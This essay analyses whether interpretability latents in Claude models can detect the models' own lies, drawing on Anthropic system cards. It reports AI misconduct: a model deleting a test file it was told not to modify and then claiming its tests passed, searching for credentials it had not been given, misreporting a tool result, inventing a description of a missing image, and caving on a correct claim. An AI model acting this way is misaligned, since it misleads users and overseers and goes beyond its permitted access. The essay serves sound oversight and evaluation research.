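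In another transcript, the two methods gave different results. The model deleted a test file that it had been instructed not to modify. It then reported that all five target tests passed, but did not mention the deletion. A latent for knowingly breaking rules fired during the deletion. The verbalizer described thoughts about a grader on about 10% of tokens, but the researchers found no latent for awareness of a grader. They suspect the dictionary was too small to have learned one. A latent for the model's own lies could be missing for the same reason.

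### Steering a latent for risky code

Anthropic steered some latents for misconduct in Mythos Preview. In one transcript, the model searched for login credentials it hadn't been given, and a latent for "unsafe and risky code" fired periodically. Lowering this latent made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. Raising it also reduced the searching, because the model more often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, a moderate increase made misconduct more common, but a larger one made it less common.

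The researchers suggest that latents correlated with overeager, deceptive or rule-breaking actions represent both an action and its badness, so weak steering makes the action more salient while strong steering triggers a refusal. They saw this pattern repeatedly. If it holds for deception latents in other models, the direction of a steering effect is weak evidence of what a latent represents. For example, Llama's truthfulness fell when Berg and colleagues amplified deception latents, but it might have risen at another steering strength.

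Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also reports that the model sometimes took reckless actions for a user and that its internal activity indicated awareness that they were transgressive. Representing an action as forbidden is different from representing a statement as false. Other cases in the card would test an own-lie latent more directly, such as one in which Claude said it had tested its work end to end when it had not.

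### False reports about a tool and an image

The most promising evidence of a latent for a model's own lies comes from a maths problem in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. A tool returned 492 when the correct answer was 491, and Claude told the user that the tool had returned 491. Latents for bugs and deception were active, so the researchers investigated whether Claude had meant to deceive.

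Anthropic built an attribution graph, which traces how latents influence one another and the output. The graph showed two competing processes. One copied "ends in 92" from the tool's result. The other, which determined the output, retrieved "ends in 91" from a calculation Claude had made while reading the question. Anthropic concludes that the substitution came from this earlier calculation rather than from any intention to deceive.

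Latents for deception, false information and deliberate errors nevertheless fired on tokens after Claude wrote 491. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it asked questions such as whether Claude was sure the output was 491. The researchers infer that the model recognised the discrepancy after making the claim and interpreted its own behaviour as misleading. On this account, the latents fired in response to the false report and did not cause it.

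The task was a calculation, so neither deceit as a topic nor an instruction to lie obviously explains why the latent fired. The example fits the case in the four-case test where the model makes a false statement and the text doesn't discuss deceit. But the statement is also a contextual falsehood, so a latent for contradictions or mistakes would fire on it too. Anthropic doesn't report a matched run in which the tool returned 491 and Claude reported it correctly, or one in which the user made the false claim.

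Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) also describes a search in the opposite direction, starting from transcripts already flagged for concerning behaviour. The researchers gave a Claude-based investigator access to every latent active on these transcripts and told it to look for places where the model's internal representations were inconsistent with its stated reasoning. The most notable pattern was "knowing dishonesty", in which the activations indicated that the model knew its output was wrong, though not necessarily that it had a strategic motive.

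In one example, a user asked Claude to describe an image that wasn't there, and Claude made up a description. Claude never acknowledged in its written reasoning that the image was missing, but a "missing attachment" latent fired while it reasoned. In another, Claude abandoned a correct claim when the user objected, and a "not legitimate" latent fired.

Neither label mentions deception, so a keyword search like the one in Secret Agenda would have missed both latents. The "missing attachment" latent should also fire when Claude honestly replies that there is no image, so it isn't an own-lie latent. It is evidence of what the model believed, and a reader can detect the lie only by comparing that belief with the reply. Auditors could catch some knowing falsehoods this way even if no latent for lying exists, but they would need a different latent for each fact.

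The investigator could also find such inconsistencies by chance, because hundreds of latents may be active over a long transcript and it chooses which ones to report. Anthropic doesn't report any results from giving the investigator honest transcripts without telling it they were honest.

### Latents that fired when Claude wasn't deceiving anyone

An Opus 4.5 latent for "fraud/deception" would be a poor lie detector. It fires on scams, especially those in which someone assumes a false identity, and it makes the words "fake", "false" and "disguise" more likely. Anthropic found that it also often fired when a prompt asked Claude to play a human character, even in a harmless exercise for call-centre staff.

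Another prompt began with an instruction to write empathetic, professional emails and later included one to make users believe they were speaking with a real human. The latent was already active on the opening instruction. Claude processes text from left to right, so the later instruction couldn't have affected that activation.

Anthropic can't rule out that the model regarded the role-play as deceptive. It also suggests that the model may have been checking for deception so that it could refuse if necessary. A simpler possibility is that the latent tracks false identities as a topic, which would cover both con men and requests to play a human. In any case, the latent fired on a request, before Claude had asserted anything.

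In Opus 4.6, latents for harmful, illegal and deceptive behaviour also fired on a user's request for software to disguise safety tests so that the model being tested couldn't recognise them. They became active around the line that described this aim, and Claude openly declined to help. Topic latents should fire on text about deceit even when the model is honest, as it was here. Anthropic likewise interprets the activations as showing how the model regarded the user's request.

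### Lies that the latents might miss

When auditors find transcripts because a latent fired, they can show that some alarms were correct. They can't tell how many lies the latent missed. Suppose that a latent flags 1,000 of 100,000 transcripts, and that reviewers find lies in 200 of those. Two very different situations could produce this result:

| | Useful latent | Useless latent |
|---|---|---|
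| Lies in all 100,000 transcripts | 250 | 20,000 |
| Lies among the 1,000 flagged | 200 | 200 |
| Share of lies caught | 80% | 1% |
| Share of honest transcripts flagged | 0.8% | 1% |

In the right-hand column, the latent is unrelated to lying, because it flags 1% of transcripts whether or not they contain a lie. The auditors still have 200 genuine cases to choose from for publication. They could distinguish the two situations by reviewing a random sample of 1,000 unflagged transcripts, in which they should find about 200 lies if the latent is useless, and most likely one or none if it is useful.

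Anthropic doesn't report such a sample for the pipeline it used on Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, or how many flagged transcripts passed each stage of filtering. The pipeline can still be worth running even if it misses some examples, since it found misconduct that the company in some cases later corrected in training.

Anthropic monitored a hand-picked set of latents during part of Opus 4.5's training and saw no substantial increase in the activation of those for deception. This is reassuring only if those latents usually fire when the model deceives. The transcripts from which the Opus 4.8 investigator started could help to test this, because researchers found them through the model's behaviour rather than its latents. The researchers could record the proportion of dishonest transcripts in which deception latents chosen beforehand also fired. Anthropic hasn't published that proportion.

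The Opus 4.5 search results and the Opus 4.6 maths problem largely avoid this problem, because automated tests of behaviour found them before anyone read the latents. But the researchers then had millions of latents to choose from. Suppose that 100 of them had names connected with concealment, and that each fired somewhere in 1% of honest transcripts, independently of the others. The share of honest transcripts with at least one of them active would be

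1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

An auditor who looked for any such latent would therefore find one in most honest transcripts. Auditors can avoid this by choosing the latents in advance, as the training pipeline mostly did, or by checking one latent in new transcripts, as Anthropic did with "holding back one's true thoughts".

### Comparison with the Gemma and Llama dictionaries

Anthropic's readings look very different from the silence of labelled latents in Gemma, but the dictionaries differ too.

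| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemma Scope | Goodfire's Llama dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents | about 3 million | about 16,000 to 1 million | 65,536 |
| Source of activations | a snapshot from assistant training | mostly base models | chat models |
| Training text | not described | mostly English pretraining text | users' chats with older chatbots |
| Access | Anthropic only | public | public |

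A dictionary of 3 million latents can make finer distinctions than one of 16,000. It has room for separate latents for holding back thoughts, giving fake explanations and committing fraud, while the smaller one might combine these or have no latent for some of them. Anthropic also trained its dictionary on a model that was already learning to be an assistant, which should make latents about an assistant's conduct more likely. These differences could explain why Claude's latents fired and Gemma's mostly didn't, though Claude is also much more capable.

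The researchers' methods could also explain the difference. DeLeeuw and colleagues chose Gemma latents by label and checked whether they fired during lies in one game. In several of the Claude cases, Anthropic started with a suspicious transcript and reported the notable latents that were active. If someone had searched all the active latents in the Gemma transcripts for relevant labels, they might have found some there too.

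Outside researchers can't settle this for Claude, because Anthropic has released neither the models' weights nor the dictionaries. They have to rely on the examples and interpretations that Anthropic chooses to publish. For Gemma and Llama, anyone can download the dictionaries and rerun a test with honest controls. Anthropic could run the four-case test on its own models and publish how often each latent fired in each case, without releasing either.
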